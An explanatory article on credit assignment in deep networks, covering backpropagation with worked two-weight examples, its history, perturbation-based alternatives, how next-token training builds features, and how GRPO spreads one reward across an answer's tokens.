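# Credit assignment in deep networks, and why the capabilities it produces are hard to explain

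## The problem of deciding which connections to change

Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each part of a system contributed to a result, so that a learner can adjust the parts to do better next time. In an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current language models and image recognisers, the parts are adjustable numbers called weights, and the largest networks have trillions of them.

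A network begins training with more or less random weights and produces useless output. The training procedure then changes the weights slightly, many thousands of times, using a known rule that fits on a page of a textbook. The trained network may be able to translate a letter or solve an arithmetic problem, but nobody designed the steps it uses, and in most cases nobody can yet describe them.

### Layers, weights and a training step

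A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit holds a single number, its activation. The activations of the first layer encode the input, for example the brightness of every pixel in an image. A unit in the next layer takes the activations of the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. A large positive weight therefore means that one unit strongly raises another, a negative weight means that it pushes the other down, and a weight of zero amounts to no connection at all. Ororbia (2023), in *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, a survey of learning algorithms, writes the operation in two short equations, which in simplified notation are

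h = W · z  and  z′ = φ(h)

Here z is the list of activations in one layer, W is the table of weights leading out of it, φ is the fixed function, and z′ is the list of activations in the next layer. The function φ must be nonlinear, because if its graph were a straight line, a single layer could do the work of any stack of layers.

*Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards, 2017) uses a small network to recognise handwritten digits. It has 784 input units (one per pixel), 500 units in a middle or "hidden" layer, and 10 output units (one per digit). These units imitate biological neurons and are more elaborate than the ones described above, but an ordinary network of the same shape has 392,000 weights between the first two layers and 5,000 between the last two.

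Training needs a measure of how wrong the output is, called the loss. For a task with a fixed set of possible answers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. If an image shows a 7, the loss is about 2.3 when the network gives "7" a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 when it gives "7" a probability of 0.9. Language models use the same kind of loss. Their input is a stretch of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the token that comes next counts as the correct answer.

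In each training step, the computer runs a new batch of examples through the network and averages the loss. It then calculates, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone increased a little. The full list of these rates is the gradient. Finally, it moves each weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Ororbia treats the last two operations as separate components, a credit assignment process that produces the proposed adjustments and an update rule that applies them. The separation is useful because engineers often change the update rule while keeping the same credit assignment process.

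Published figures for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, show the scale at which this procedure is now used. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an American model with 400 billion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens. Kimi (2026) announced Kimi K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion weights.

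All three are "mixture-of-experts" models. Many of their layers contain a large number of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's larger model has 384 experts per layer and selects six, alongside one that is always on, so only 49 billion of its weights are used for any given token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). An expert that was not selected for a token did not contribute to the prediction, so its weights receive no credit or blame for it.

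Each update changes the weights only slightly. DeepSeek's published settings suggest that a typical weight moved by around 0.00004 per update when the learning rate, the number that scales every update, was at its highest. The largest batches held 94.4 million tokens, so the whole run took at least about 350,000 updates, and somewhat more in practice because the early batches were smaller.

### Credit and blame for a single weight

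The hard step is computing how the loss depends on each weight. This is simple for a weight in the last layer, because it acts directly on the output, but an earlier weight affects the output only through the layers after it.

Information available at an early connection alone cannot determine whether its weight should increase or decrease, because the effect of a change also depends on later weights. Suppose an input of 1 passes through two weights in a row, 0.5 and then 2, with no bending function. The output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the correct output is larger than 1, the first weight should increase, since raising it by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02. But if the second weight is −2, the same increase lowers the output by 0.02 and makes the error larger, even though the first weight, its input and the unit it feeds are the same as before. If the second weight is zero, changing the first has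 no effect on the output.

In a real network, an early weight also affects the output along many paths. If the unit it feeds is followed by three more hidden layers of 1,000 units each, a billion paths lead from the weight to each output unit, some raising the output and others lowering it. One could measure the total effect by changing the weight slightly and running the network again, but a model with 1.6 trillion weights would need 1.6 trillion such runs for a single update. Training is practical only because an algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the layers.

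Backpropagation computes a separate number for every weight, with its own sign and size. Training requires this because a network that gives the right answer still contains many weights that pushed the output away from that answer. Popular accounts tend to leave this out. CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023), a broadcast about the computer scientist who helped make backpropagation widely known, described a message that travels back down through the layers after a success and signals that the pathway was right, so that correct connections get stronger and wrong ones weaker. The backward direction is accurate, but a single verdict for the whole pathway would not determine how to change each weight.

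The name of the problem goes back to 1961, when Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, discussed it in a survey of the field. He was thinking mainly of programs that play games. A chess program gets its result at the end of the game, after a vast number of internal decisions, and Minsky asked how anyone could divide the credit among them. He argued that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit works only in machines whose parts are fairly independent of one another, and that such machines are correspondingly weak at solving problems. He added that many of the people then working on random neural nets did not seem to find the question urgent.

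Minsky's example of failure was a program by R. M. Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs. It generated random sequences of 64 instructions, ran them on a simple task such as combining two bits, and after each success made the instructions involved more likely to appear again in the same positions. It learned a few extremely simple tasks, but took roughly a thousand times longer than random search would have. Minsky argued that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together. An instruction that helps in one program may ruin another, the same kind of dependence as in the pair of weights.

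Researchers now distinguish two forms of the problem. Temporal credit assignment is the problem of finding which earlier action led to a later result, such as which of forty moves lost a chess game. Structural credit assignment is the problem of finding which part of the system was responsible. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025), a survey of learning methods drawn from neuroscience, starts with the chess case, moves on to the neurons that contributed to a decision, and settles on the parameters as the most useful level because those are what learning changes. The two forms often occur together. A chess program that has identified its losing move still has to find which of its weights led it to choose that move, and a network's hidden layers make this structural problem hard.

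### Three questions about a trained network

In the CBS broadcast, the interviewer, Scott Pelley, objected to the idea that nobody knows exactly how these systems work, since people had designed them. Hinton disagreed, saying, "What we did was we designed the learning algorithm." He compared this to designing the principle of evolution. Applied to data, he said, the algorithm produces complicated networks that are good at doing things, but people do not really understand exactly how the networks do them. He acknowledged that researchers have a good rough idea of what is going on, at least until it gets complicated.

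Hinton's answer separates three questions that discussions of neural networks often conflate. The first is how each weight should change after a given batch of examples. The second is what mechanism all the changes have built, where a mechanism means the steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output, described so that a person can follow and test them. The third is why training built that mechanism when others would also have worked.

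The gradient gives the exact rate at which the loss changes when any one weight changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. But training changes all the weights at once, and their effects interact. In the earlier example with weights of 0.5 and 2, raising both by 0.01 takes the output to 1.0251, very close to the 1.025 predicted by adding their separate effects. Raising both by 0.5 takes it to 2.5, while the same method predicts 2.25. This is one reason training uses small steps. The gradient is reliable only close to the current weights, so the procedure has to recompute it after every step.

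The list of weights describes a network completely in the sense that anyone with a large enough computer can use it to reproduce every output, but it does not explain how the network adds two numbers. After its main training, and before any of the later stages that turn such a model into an assistant, the larger DeepSeek model correctly answered 92.6% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, when given eight worked examples first. The score shows that the model has the ability, but many different procedures could produce it, from something like the method taught in schools to a large collection of partial shortcuts, and these would fail on different problems. Researchers have worked out the procedure for some small networks and for particular behaviours of large ones, but not for most abilities of most models.

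Even a full description of a mechanism would not explain why training produced it. Many settings of the weights can give a similar loss on the same data. The result of a particular run may depend on the random starting weights, the order of the examples or details of the update rule. An explanation would have to show which of these mattered and what would have happened if they had been different. Some researchers reply that the learning rule, together with the data and the architecture, is the best explanation anyone should expect.

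Engineers who train these models face a practical version of this difficulty. During DeepSeek's training runs, the loss repeatedly spiked. The engineers traced the spikes to extreme activation values in the expert layers, which the routing component seemed to make worse. They capped certain values inside the experts at 10, and whenever a spike occurred, they had the router choose experts using a slightly older copy of the weights. Both remedies worked, but *DeepSeek-V4* leaves open the theoretical question of why. Arcee trained a model with 400 billion weights without a single spike, so such trouble is not inevitable. But DeepSeek's engineers had access to every weight and every update, and they still had to find out by experiment how a long sequence of updates would behave.

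### The same problem in the brain

The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, faces credit assignment too. Its neurons also form networks with many stages, and they learn largely through lasting changes in the strength of synapses, the connections between them. Guerguiev and colleagues point out that the effect on behaviour of a change in an early sensory area depends on the connections between that area and the ones that control decisions and movement. Hinton told CBS News that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, compared with roughly one trillion in the biggest chatbots of the time, though a synapse and a weight are not equivalent units. According to *Deep Learning*, a commentary in the journal *eLife*, the central difficulty is that a neuron receives information only from the neurons that connect to it, whereas an engineer can deliver an error signal to any weight in an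 artificial network. Neuroscientists have proposed several rules that could work under this restriction, but according to Etter the precise rule that governs synaptic change remains unknown. How each connection in the brain should change is therefore still an open question, although it has an exact answer in an artificial network.

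## How backpropagation computes a change for every weight

Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute exactly how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Under this rule, rates of change along a chain of causes multiply. If a small increase in a weight raises a unit's activation by twice as much, and the loss falls three times as fast as the activation rises, then the loss falls six times as fast as the weight rises. The algorithm applies the rule one layer at a time, working backward from the output, so each layer's calculation can reuse the results for the layer after it.

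### The forward pass and the backward pass

The computer first runs the network in the ordinary way, which is the forward pass. With a number k for each layer, the two equations from Ororbia's survey become

hₖ = Wₖ zₖ₋₁  and  zₖ = φ(hₖ)

Layer k receives the activations zₖ₋₁, computes the weighted sums hₖ and passes on the activations zₖ. The computer keeps these values in memory because the backward pass uses them.

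The backward pass gives every unit a second number, its error, which textbooks write as δ (delta). A unit's error is the rate at which the loss changes as the unit's weighted sum increases. It is positive if a slightly higher sum would increase the loss and negative if it would reduce the loss.

The error at the output comes directly from the loss. If the loss is half the squared difference between the output and a target, and the output unit has no bending function, the error is the output minus the target. If the network produces probabilities and uses the logarithmic loss described earlier, the error for each possible answer is the probability the network gave it, minus 1 if the answer is correct. For example, if the correct digit is "7" and the network gives it a probability of 0.1, the error at that output is −0.9. If the network gives "1" a probability of 0.2, the error at that output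 is 0.2.

Hidden units have no target of their own. Their errors come from the errors of the next layer:

δₖ = (Wₖ₊₁ᵀ δₖ₊₁) ⊙ φ′(hₖ)

The small T marks the transposed table, which holds the same weights with rows and columns exchanged. On the forward pass, multiplying by the original table sums the weighted inputs to each unit. Multiplying by the transposed table gives each unit the sum of the errors of all the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and φ′ is the slope of the fixed function at the unit's current sum.

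Suppose a hidden unit feeds three others through weights of 1, 2 and −3, and their errors are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1. The weighted total is 0.2 − 1.0 − 0.3 = −1.1. If φ turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, its slope is 0 for negative sums and 1 for positive ones. Multiplying the total by this slope gives the hidden unit an error of −1.1 if its sum is positive and zero if its sum is negative, because a slight change in a negative sum would leave the activation at zero.

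Once a layer has its errors, the gradient for its weights takes one more multiplication:

∂L/∂Wₖ = δₖ zₖ₋₁ᵀ

For a single weight, this is the error of the unit it leads to, times the activation of the unit it comes from. With an error of −1.1 and an incoming activation of 0.5, the gradient is −0.55. If the incoming activation is zero, so is the gradient, since the weight had no effect on this example. The simplest update rule then moves every weight against its gradient:

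Wₖ ← Wₖ − η ∂L/∂Wₖ

where η is the learning rate, or step size.

Working backward makes the calculation practical. The effect of an early weight on the output is a sum over all the paths between them, where each path contributes the product of the rates along it. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, notes that the work of adding up these paths directly typically grows exponentially with depth. The backward recursion avoids this by computing one total for each unit, covering everything downstream of it, and reusing that total for every path through the unit. In the earlier example of a unit followed by three hidden layers of 1,000 units each, about two million multiplications replace a direct sum over a billion paths to an output.

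Backpropagation uses the forward weights in reverse, which is known as weight transport. Ikemoto (2026) explains in *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* that weight transport is also a standard objection to backpropagation as a theory of the brain.

### A network with two weights

The two-weight example from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. The input is 1, the first weight w1 is 0.5, the second weight w2 is 2, and there is no bending function. The target is now 3, and the loss is half the squared error.

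On the forward pass, the middle unit takes the value 0.5 and the output is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The loss is half of (1 − 3)², which is 2.

On the backward pass, the output error is 1 − 3 = −2. The gradient for w2 is this error times the activation entering w2, −2 × 0.5 = −1. The error at the middle unit is w2 times the output error, 2 × −2 = −4, and the gradient for w1 is −4 × 1 = −4. The first weight gets four times as much credit because w2 doubles the effect of a change in w1 on the output, while the activation of 0.5 halves the effect of a change in w2.

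With a step size of 0.1, w1 rises to 0.9 and w2 to 2.1. The output becomes 1.89 and the loss falls to 0.616. Based on the gradient alone, the loss would have fallen by 0.1 × (4² + 1²) = 1.7, to 0.30. Changing one weight at a time shows where the difference comes from.

| Weights changed | Output | Loss predicted by the gradient | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.000 |
| w1 only | 1.80 | 0.40 | 0.720 |
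| w2 only | 1.05 | 1.90 | 1.901 |
| both | 1.89 | 0.30 | 0.616 |

Moving w1 alone produces almost all of the shortfall. The gradient of −4 was correct when the output was 2 below its target, but the error shrinks as the output approaches the target, so the last part of the step reduces the loss less than the first part.

Each weight's credit is correct only while the other weights stay fixed, which is easier to see in the output. Separately, the two changes would add 0.80 and 0.05, giving 1.85, but the output is 1.89. Backpropagation computed the credit for w2 with a middle activation of 0.5, but the change in w1 raised that activation to 0.9, so the extra 0.1 in w2 added 0.09 to the output instead of 0.05.

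*A Theoretical Framework for Inference Learning* (2022) describes the same effect in deep networks. According to the paper, an update to a layer works as intended only if the layer receives similar activations before and after the update, and changes to earlier layers generally make them less similar. Some proposed rules for learning in the brain let the activations settle before changing any weights, partly to avoid this problem.

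An engineer could also avoid it by updating one layer, then recomputing the gradient before updating the next. In the two-weight network, changing w1 first and then recalculating the credit for w2 brings the loss to 0.608 instead of 0.616. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the two procedures in *Predicting Block-Coordinate Performance via Cross-Curvature*, using three settings that included an eight-layer network that learned to recognise digits. In all three, updating in sequence gave a lower loss early in training, but updating everything at once gave a lower loss later.

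Ignoring interactions between layers may slow training only moderately. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) reports tests on language models with 150 million weights, using a computationally demanding method that accounts for curvature, which is how the gradient changes as the weights change. A version that left out the curvature linking different layers needed 1.4 times as many steps as the full method to reach the same loss. The models were small and the batches very large, so the result may not carry over to ordinary training.

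### Several inventions of one algorithm

Several people discovered the backward recursion independently, some of them without neural networks in mind. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described it in his 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors. He wanted to know how a small error at each step of a long calculation affects the final result. This is mathematically the same question as credit assignment, with rounding errors in place of changes to units. Griewank writes that Linnainmaa did not promote the method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and that it attracted little attention for years.

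The historical overview *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) identifies this thesis as apparently the first explicit description of efficient backpropagation, and dates the first application to neural networks to Paul Werbos's work in 1981. Werbos had already discussed the idea in his 1974 doctoral thesis, according to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022). Who invented backpropagation depends on what counts as the same algorithm. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) traces its essence to a control theory principle from around 1960.

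*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) popularized the method and showed that it could give hidden units a useful role that no one had specified. One of the paper's networks learned facts about an English and an Italian family tree, such as who was whose aunt. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it answered the other four correctly. The input had a separate unit for each person and no information about how people resembled each other, but hidden units came to represent nationality, generation and branch of the family. In an interview published in 2018, Hinton confirmed that many people had invented backpropagation before 1986, and said his contribution was to show that it learns such representations.

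### The cost of trial and error

Nudging one weight at a time is slower than backpropagation, but it gives nearly the same gradients without a backward pass. In the two-weight example, raising w1 by 0.01 changes the loss from 2 to 1.9602, a rate of −3.98. Raising w2 by 0.01 gives a rate of about −1.00. With n weights, this method takes n + 1 runs of the network, including one with the weights unchanged.

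Backpropagation has no such dependence on n. Griewank shows that computing a gradient takes at most a small multiple of the operations in the original calculation, however many variables there are. Counting only multiplications, the multiple is three. In a layered network, this is because a typical weight takes part in one multiplication on the forward pass and two on the backward pass, one to carry the error back and one to compute the weight's own gradient.

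Backpropagation's efficiency depends on the loss being a single number. Computing separate gradients for 1,000 outputs would generally take about 1,000 times as much computation. Backpropagation also requires memory, because the computer must hold the intermediate activations until the backward pass reaches them. Engineers can reduce the memory needed by storing only some activations and recalculating the rest when needed.

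A less laborious experiment, called weight perturbation, is to change all the weights at once by small random amounts, see whether the loss improves, and credit each weight according to the direction it moved. If both weights in the example rise by the same tiny amount, the loss falls at a rate of 5, and the method assigns −5 to each. If w1 rises while w2 falls, the loss falls at a rate of 3, and the method assigns −3 to w1 and +3 to w2, which is the wrong sign for w2. The two estimates average to −4 for w1 and −1 for w2, exactly the gradient. Weight perturbation is therefore right on average, but in any one trial each weight also gets credit for the effects of all the others.

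That contamination grows with the size of the network. Hübotter, Thill and colleagues (2026), in *An Educated Guess*, give the expected squared error of the estimate, for very small perturbations, as

(m + μ₄ − 2)/n × ‖g‖²

where m is the number of weights, n is now the number of trials, and ‖g‖² is the squared length of the gradient. The constant μ₄ depends on the kind of randomness and is 1 for equal steps up or down. With two weights and one trial the factor is 1, and the squared error should be 4² + 1² = 17. The estimates above do each miss by 1 for the first weight and 4 for the second, which gives 17. With a million weights and one trial, the factor is about a million. Keeping the estimate equally accurate requires a number of trials that grows in proportion to the number of weights.

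Perturbing the activations is more efficient. This estimates each unit's error, and multiplying that error by the incoming activations then gives the weight gradients, as usual. In the digit network described earlier, the first layer has 392,000 weights but only 500 units, so there are 500 errors to estimate. But the number of trials still grows with the number of units. Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, derive an approximate formula for how well the estimate lines up with the true gradient. For a layer of 1,000 units, the estimate is about 84 degrees from the true gradient after ten perturbations and about 45 degrees after a thousand.

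Inoue (2026), in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, compared weight perturbation with backpropagation on a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. After ten passes through the images, a network with one hidden layer reached 90.2% accuracy with weight perturbation and 97.4% with backpropagation. With large batches and around 450,000 updates, weight perturbation eventually reached about 97%, but at a batch size of 4,000 that amounts to 30,000 passes through the images. Its main disadvantage on this shallow network was therefore speed. With five hidden layers, weight perturbation reached only 73.1% after ten passes, and it did not match backpropagation in the longer runs either.

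Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) report a surprising exception in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. They further trained existing language models with about seven billion weights on small Sudoku and number puzzles, using only 30 random perturbations per step. By their formula, the random sideways part of each update should be about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. The models improved anyway, even during long stretches in which all 30 perturbed copies scored worse than the original. They propose that random perturbations in so many dimensions have almost the same length, so they all do a similar amount of general damage. The remaining differences in the copies' scores still indicate which directions are better.

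This kind of further training may also be easier than the number of weights suggests. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites evidence that a few directions account for most of the improvement. According to *GRZO* (2026), other methods exploit this by perturbing only some of the weights, or by restricting the perturbations to patterns that relatively few numbers can describe. But these language models had already gained their abilities through ordinary training. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of learning methods, finds that backpropagation and its close relatives still dominate at the largest scales demonstrated.

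### What a gradient leaves out

Loss predictions based on the gradient become less accurate as the step gets longer. In the two-weight example, a step size of 0.01 gives a loss of 1.833, close to the predicted 1.83. A step size of 0.5 in the same direction takes both weights to 2.5 and the output to 6.25, so the loss rises from 2 to 5.28. The predicted loss is −6.5, which is impossible because this loss cannot be negative. The gradient alone does not show how large a step can be before the prediction becomes inaccurate.

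Plain gradient steps are stable only while the largest curvature of the loss is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Lee (2026) states this usual condition in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*. Lee trained 512 small networks with a version of gradient descent that adds random noise to every step. Roughly once every 1,700 to 3,000 steps, a network's accuracy on its training examples collapsed from 100% to about 20%, then recovered within a few hundred steps. In most of the collapses Lee examined, the curvature had risen above this limit of 2/η shortly before.

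The gradient for one weight also depends on the other weights, as the earlier example with a second weight of −2 showed. A change to any layer can alter the next update of every other layer, because all the updates are computed from the same output error. Lee tested this dependence by altering one layer in a copy of a network and training the copy alongside the original. Early in training, the effect on other layers was weak and the order of the most affected layers was not stable, but later the effect was usually strongest in the neighbouring layers.

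The gradients depend just as much on the data. If the target in the example were 0 instead of 3, the gradients would be +2 and +0.5, and both weights would have to decrease. A gradient therefore measures how a small change in a weight would affect the error on particular examples at a particular point in training, and a weight with a large gradient may not be important to the network in general.

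Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, but this may not move the output straight towards its target, even when the steps are extremely small. *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (2026) shows this for deep networks without nonlinear activation functions. In these networks, the later weights amplify some parts of the output error more than others, so the output can start moving in a direction that doesn't point straight at the target.

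A gradient also does not contain a reason for the change. The −4 for w1 came from a later weight of 2 and an output error of −2, but a later weight of −4 and an error of 1 would have produced the same number. An early network by Rumelhart and colleagues shows how much a gradient omits. The network had two hidden units and learned to detect whether a pattern of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about its centre. Training took 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible patterns.

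The researchers then worked out the network's method by inspecting the trained weights. For each hidden unit, inputs at mirror-image positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero. On each side of the centre, the weights were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gave each of the eight possible half-patterns a different total, so only its mirror image on the other side could cancel it. Each gradient had specified only how to reduce the remaining error slightly, without representing symmetry or cancellation.

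### From one example to one change

Large-scale training also weakens the connection between a particular example and the resulting weight change, partly because it combines examples into batches. Suppose a batch contains the original example, with a target of 3, and a second with the same input and a target of 0. Their gradients for w1 are −4 and +2, which average to −1. The weight rises by a quarter of what it would have with the first example alone, and the prediction for the second example gets worse. Rumelhart and colleagues similarly added up the gradients from all 64 of their patterns before each change. In the DeepSeek run described earlier, a single update could combine the gradients from tens of millions of tokens.

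The update rule adds a second layer of mixing. Most large language models train with Adam or a relative of it, which Lee sets out in the common version AdamW. For every weight, the rule keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, the change is

w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η m/√v

Dividing by √v scales each weight's step relative to the typical size of its own recent gradients. On the first step, after the corrections, m is the gradient and √v is its size, so their ratio is 1 or −1. In the two-weight example, both weights would therefore rise by the same amount, apart from the shrinking described below, even though backpropagation assigned one four times as much credit as the other.

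On later steps, earlier gradients matter more. With Lee's settings, m reflects roughly the last ten updates and v roughly the last thousand, so a weight can keep moving on a batch that gives it a gradient of zero. Weight decay, the factor (1 − ηλ), also pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, whatever the examples contain. The same example can have quite different effects at different times. If a weight's recent gradients had been ten times smaller, the same new gradient would move it up to about ten times as far.

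## How credit is spread over tokens and over delayed rewards

Language models get most of their abilities from two kinds of training. In pretraining, a model predicts each next token in existing text, so every token has its own error. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model writes an answer and receives a reward for it as a whole. Both use backpropagation to compute gradients, but they assign credit for different things.

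### What next-token prediction gives credit for

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of activations for each token position and updates these lists layer by layer, using the same weights at every position. A component called attention lets each position read from earlier positions but not from later ones. The final list at each position is used to predict the next token.

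The activations at a position often contain features of the text that don't help to predict the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by splitting the gradient into three parts. They pick the activations at one position and layer, then sort the gradient by the route through which each error reaches the weights.

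Direct learning comes from the error on the next token, which passes back through the chosen activations. Pre-caching comes from errors on later tokens, which also pass back through the chosen activations because later positions read them through attention. Circuit sharing comes from error that reaches the weights by any route that bypasses the chosen activations. It still affects those activations because the weights that compute them are also used at other positions.

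The direct part is the gradient of the next token's loss minus the same gradient computed with the chosen activations treated as constants. The pre-cached part is the same difference for the losses on all later tokens. The shared part is the gradient of the total loss with the chosen activations treated as constants. The three parts add up to exactly the ordinary gradient, because the shared part restores what the two subtractions removed.

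Suppose a weight of 1 is used at two positions with inputs 1 and 2, so the activations are also 1 and 2. The first prediction is the first activation, 1. The second prediction is 3, because attention adds the first activation to the second. If the targets are 0.5 and 4, the errors are 0.5 and −1. The weight's gradient has a direct part of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and a pre-cached part of −1 × 1 = −1, both through the first activation, and a shared part of −1 × 2 = −2 through the second. The total is −2.5, so gradient descent increases the weight, although the first error alone would have decreased it.

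Rofin and colleagues tested the two indirect parts by training models without them. "Myopic" training, which other researchers had introduced in 2024, removes pre-caching by blocking the gradients that flow back through attention to earlier positions. Later positions can still read the earlier activations, but training does not adjust those activations to help them. "Untied" training limits circuit sharing by using one set of weights up to a certain position and another set after it.

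The researchers first used two toy tasks, each with ten random tokens followed by ten that depend on them. In Majority, the later tokens repeat whichever random token was most common. In Conditioned Majority, they repeat the token that most often came right after an "A". The second task takes two layers of attention, one to mark the tokens that follow an "A" and another to count the marked tokens. The marks do not help predict the random tokens, so direct learning provides no training signal for making them.

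Myopic models reached at least 96% accuracy on Majority but only 76% on Conditioned Majority. Models with pre-caching reached 99% or more on both tasks, even with untied weights. The researchers also fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas for reading a feature from the activations. While the random tokens were arriving, the probes worked worst on models that lacked both indirect parts, and restoring either part made the probes work better.

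### A patchy model of the Othello board

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 grid. Researchers have trained transformers called OthelloGPT to predict legal moves from only the earlier moves. Early work found that probes could recover the state of the board from the activations, but later work found the model's representation of the board fragile, especially when different positions allowed the same next moves.

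Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer version on about five million random games. They counted an occupied square as useful if changing the colour of its disc would change the set of legal next moves. After training, they fitted a probe for each square and repeated the run with the same starting weights and the same order of games. At every update, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved the probe's reading towards its final value, then added up these contributions over the run.

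They trained the model with Adam (described in the previous section), which does not simply add up gradients. To keep the three parts of the gradient separable, they gave each its own running average m and divided all three by the same √v. The table shows the 95% confidence intervals for the summed influence. A positive number means that this part of the gradient helped build the feature.

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
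|---|---|---|
| direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| all three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning clearly helped only with squares that affected the next move. Its influence on the other squares was indistinguishable from zero. Circuit sharing still helped with those squares, as did pre-caching to a smaller extent. A disc that is irrelevant now may matter at another point in a game, and the same weights track it at both points. This would explain why the model represents the whole board but represents some squares less reliably. In every layer, the probes decoded the useful squares more accurately, and the gap grew with depth.

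The intervals come from a single training run and the 16 central squares, so they do not show how much the result would vary between runs. The influences also fluctuated considerably during a game. A myopic Othello model represented the board much worse, as the explanation predicts, but it also trained less stably and predicted moves less accurately.

Results were similar for small language models trained on children's stories. Without pre-caching, the loss was 3.29 instead of 2.53, but probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as with it. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracked a token's position in the story.

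Retraining a large model would cost too much, so the researchers used an indirect measure on Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained Google model with about two billion weights. They removed one feature at a time and compared its effect on later predictions with its effect on the next one. Among 14,565 features, those related to code and formal structure were more common at both extremes. The later effect was about 13,700 times the immediate one for a feature linked to class and method definitions in programs. It was 0.002 times the immediate one for a feature linked to scripts and stylesheets in web pages.

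This ratio reflects the gradient only near the final weights, so it cannot establish how a feature arose earlier in training. It did allow a test of whether pre-caching explains why one can partly predict tokens several places ahead from a model's current activations. Features with a high ratio contributed less to such predictions than features with a low one. Much of this predictability may therefore be a side effect of predicting the next token, because information that helps with the next token often helps with later ones too.

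### One reward for a whole answer

Reinforcement learning has no correct next token to compare with. The model samples an answer, and a program may check only whether the final result is right. This is the temporal form of credit assignment from the chess example, with tokens in place of moves. The standard solution is the policy gradient, which Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, write in a form equivalent to

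∇J = average over sampled answers of Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ)

Here J is the expected reward, yₜ is the token at position t, and π(yₜ) is the probability that the model gave it after the question and all earlier tokens. The term ∇ log π(yₜ) is the direction in the weights that makes this token more likely, the same direction that pretraining would use if yₜ were the correct next token. The advantage, Aₜ, is a number that multiplies this direction, so the update makes the token more likely if Aₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The advantages divide credit among the tokens, and backpropagation then divides each token's credit among the weights.

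Ideally, a token's advantage is the expected reward after choosing it minus the expected reward before choosing it. Since these values aren't known exactly, a popular method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) avoids estimating them for each token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, describes sampling a group of answers to the same question, subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

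Suppose four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their average is 0.5, and so is their standard deviation, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be +1.73 and the other three would each get −0.58, so a rare success gets more credit. If all four were correct or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

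Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Suppose the question is 3 × 14 + 8, and a model writes that 3 × 14 is 40 and that 40 + 8 is 50. The two mistakes cancel, so the final answer is correct and both mistakes get an advantage of +1. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this uniform credit as a theorem and points out that even irrelevant filler gets the same credit as the decisive step. Tokens with the same advantage can still change the weights by different amounts, because a token to which the model already gave a probability close to 1 has a gradient close to zero.

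Uniform credit works for much the same reason as weight perturbation, which changes all the weights at random and gives each of them credit for the overall result. Over many answers, a step that usually causes failure gets a negative advantage more often than a positive one. But the method needs many samples to separate helpful steps from ones that merely appeared alongside them. A faulty step that often leads to the right answer can also keep gaining probability.

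Models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check the reasoning of three other models on mathematics problems and found flaws in 20% to 40% of the correct answers. When they trained a model with seven billion weights, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. Penalizing these answers slowed progress at first but led to higher accuracy in the end. They concluded that shortcuts that happen to reach the right answer help a weak model improve early in training but limit it later.

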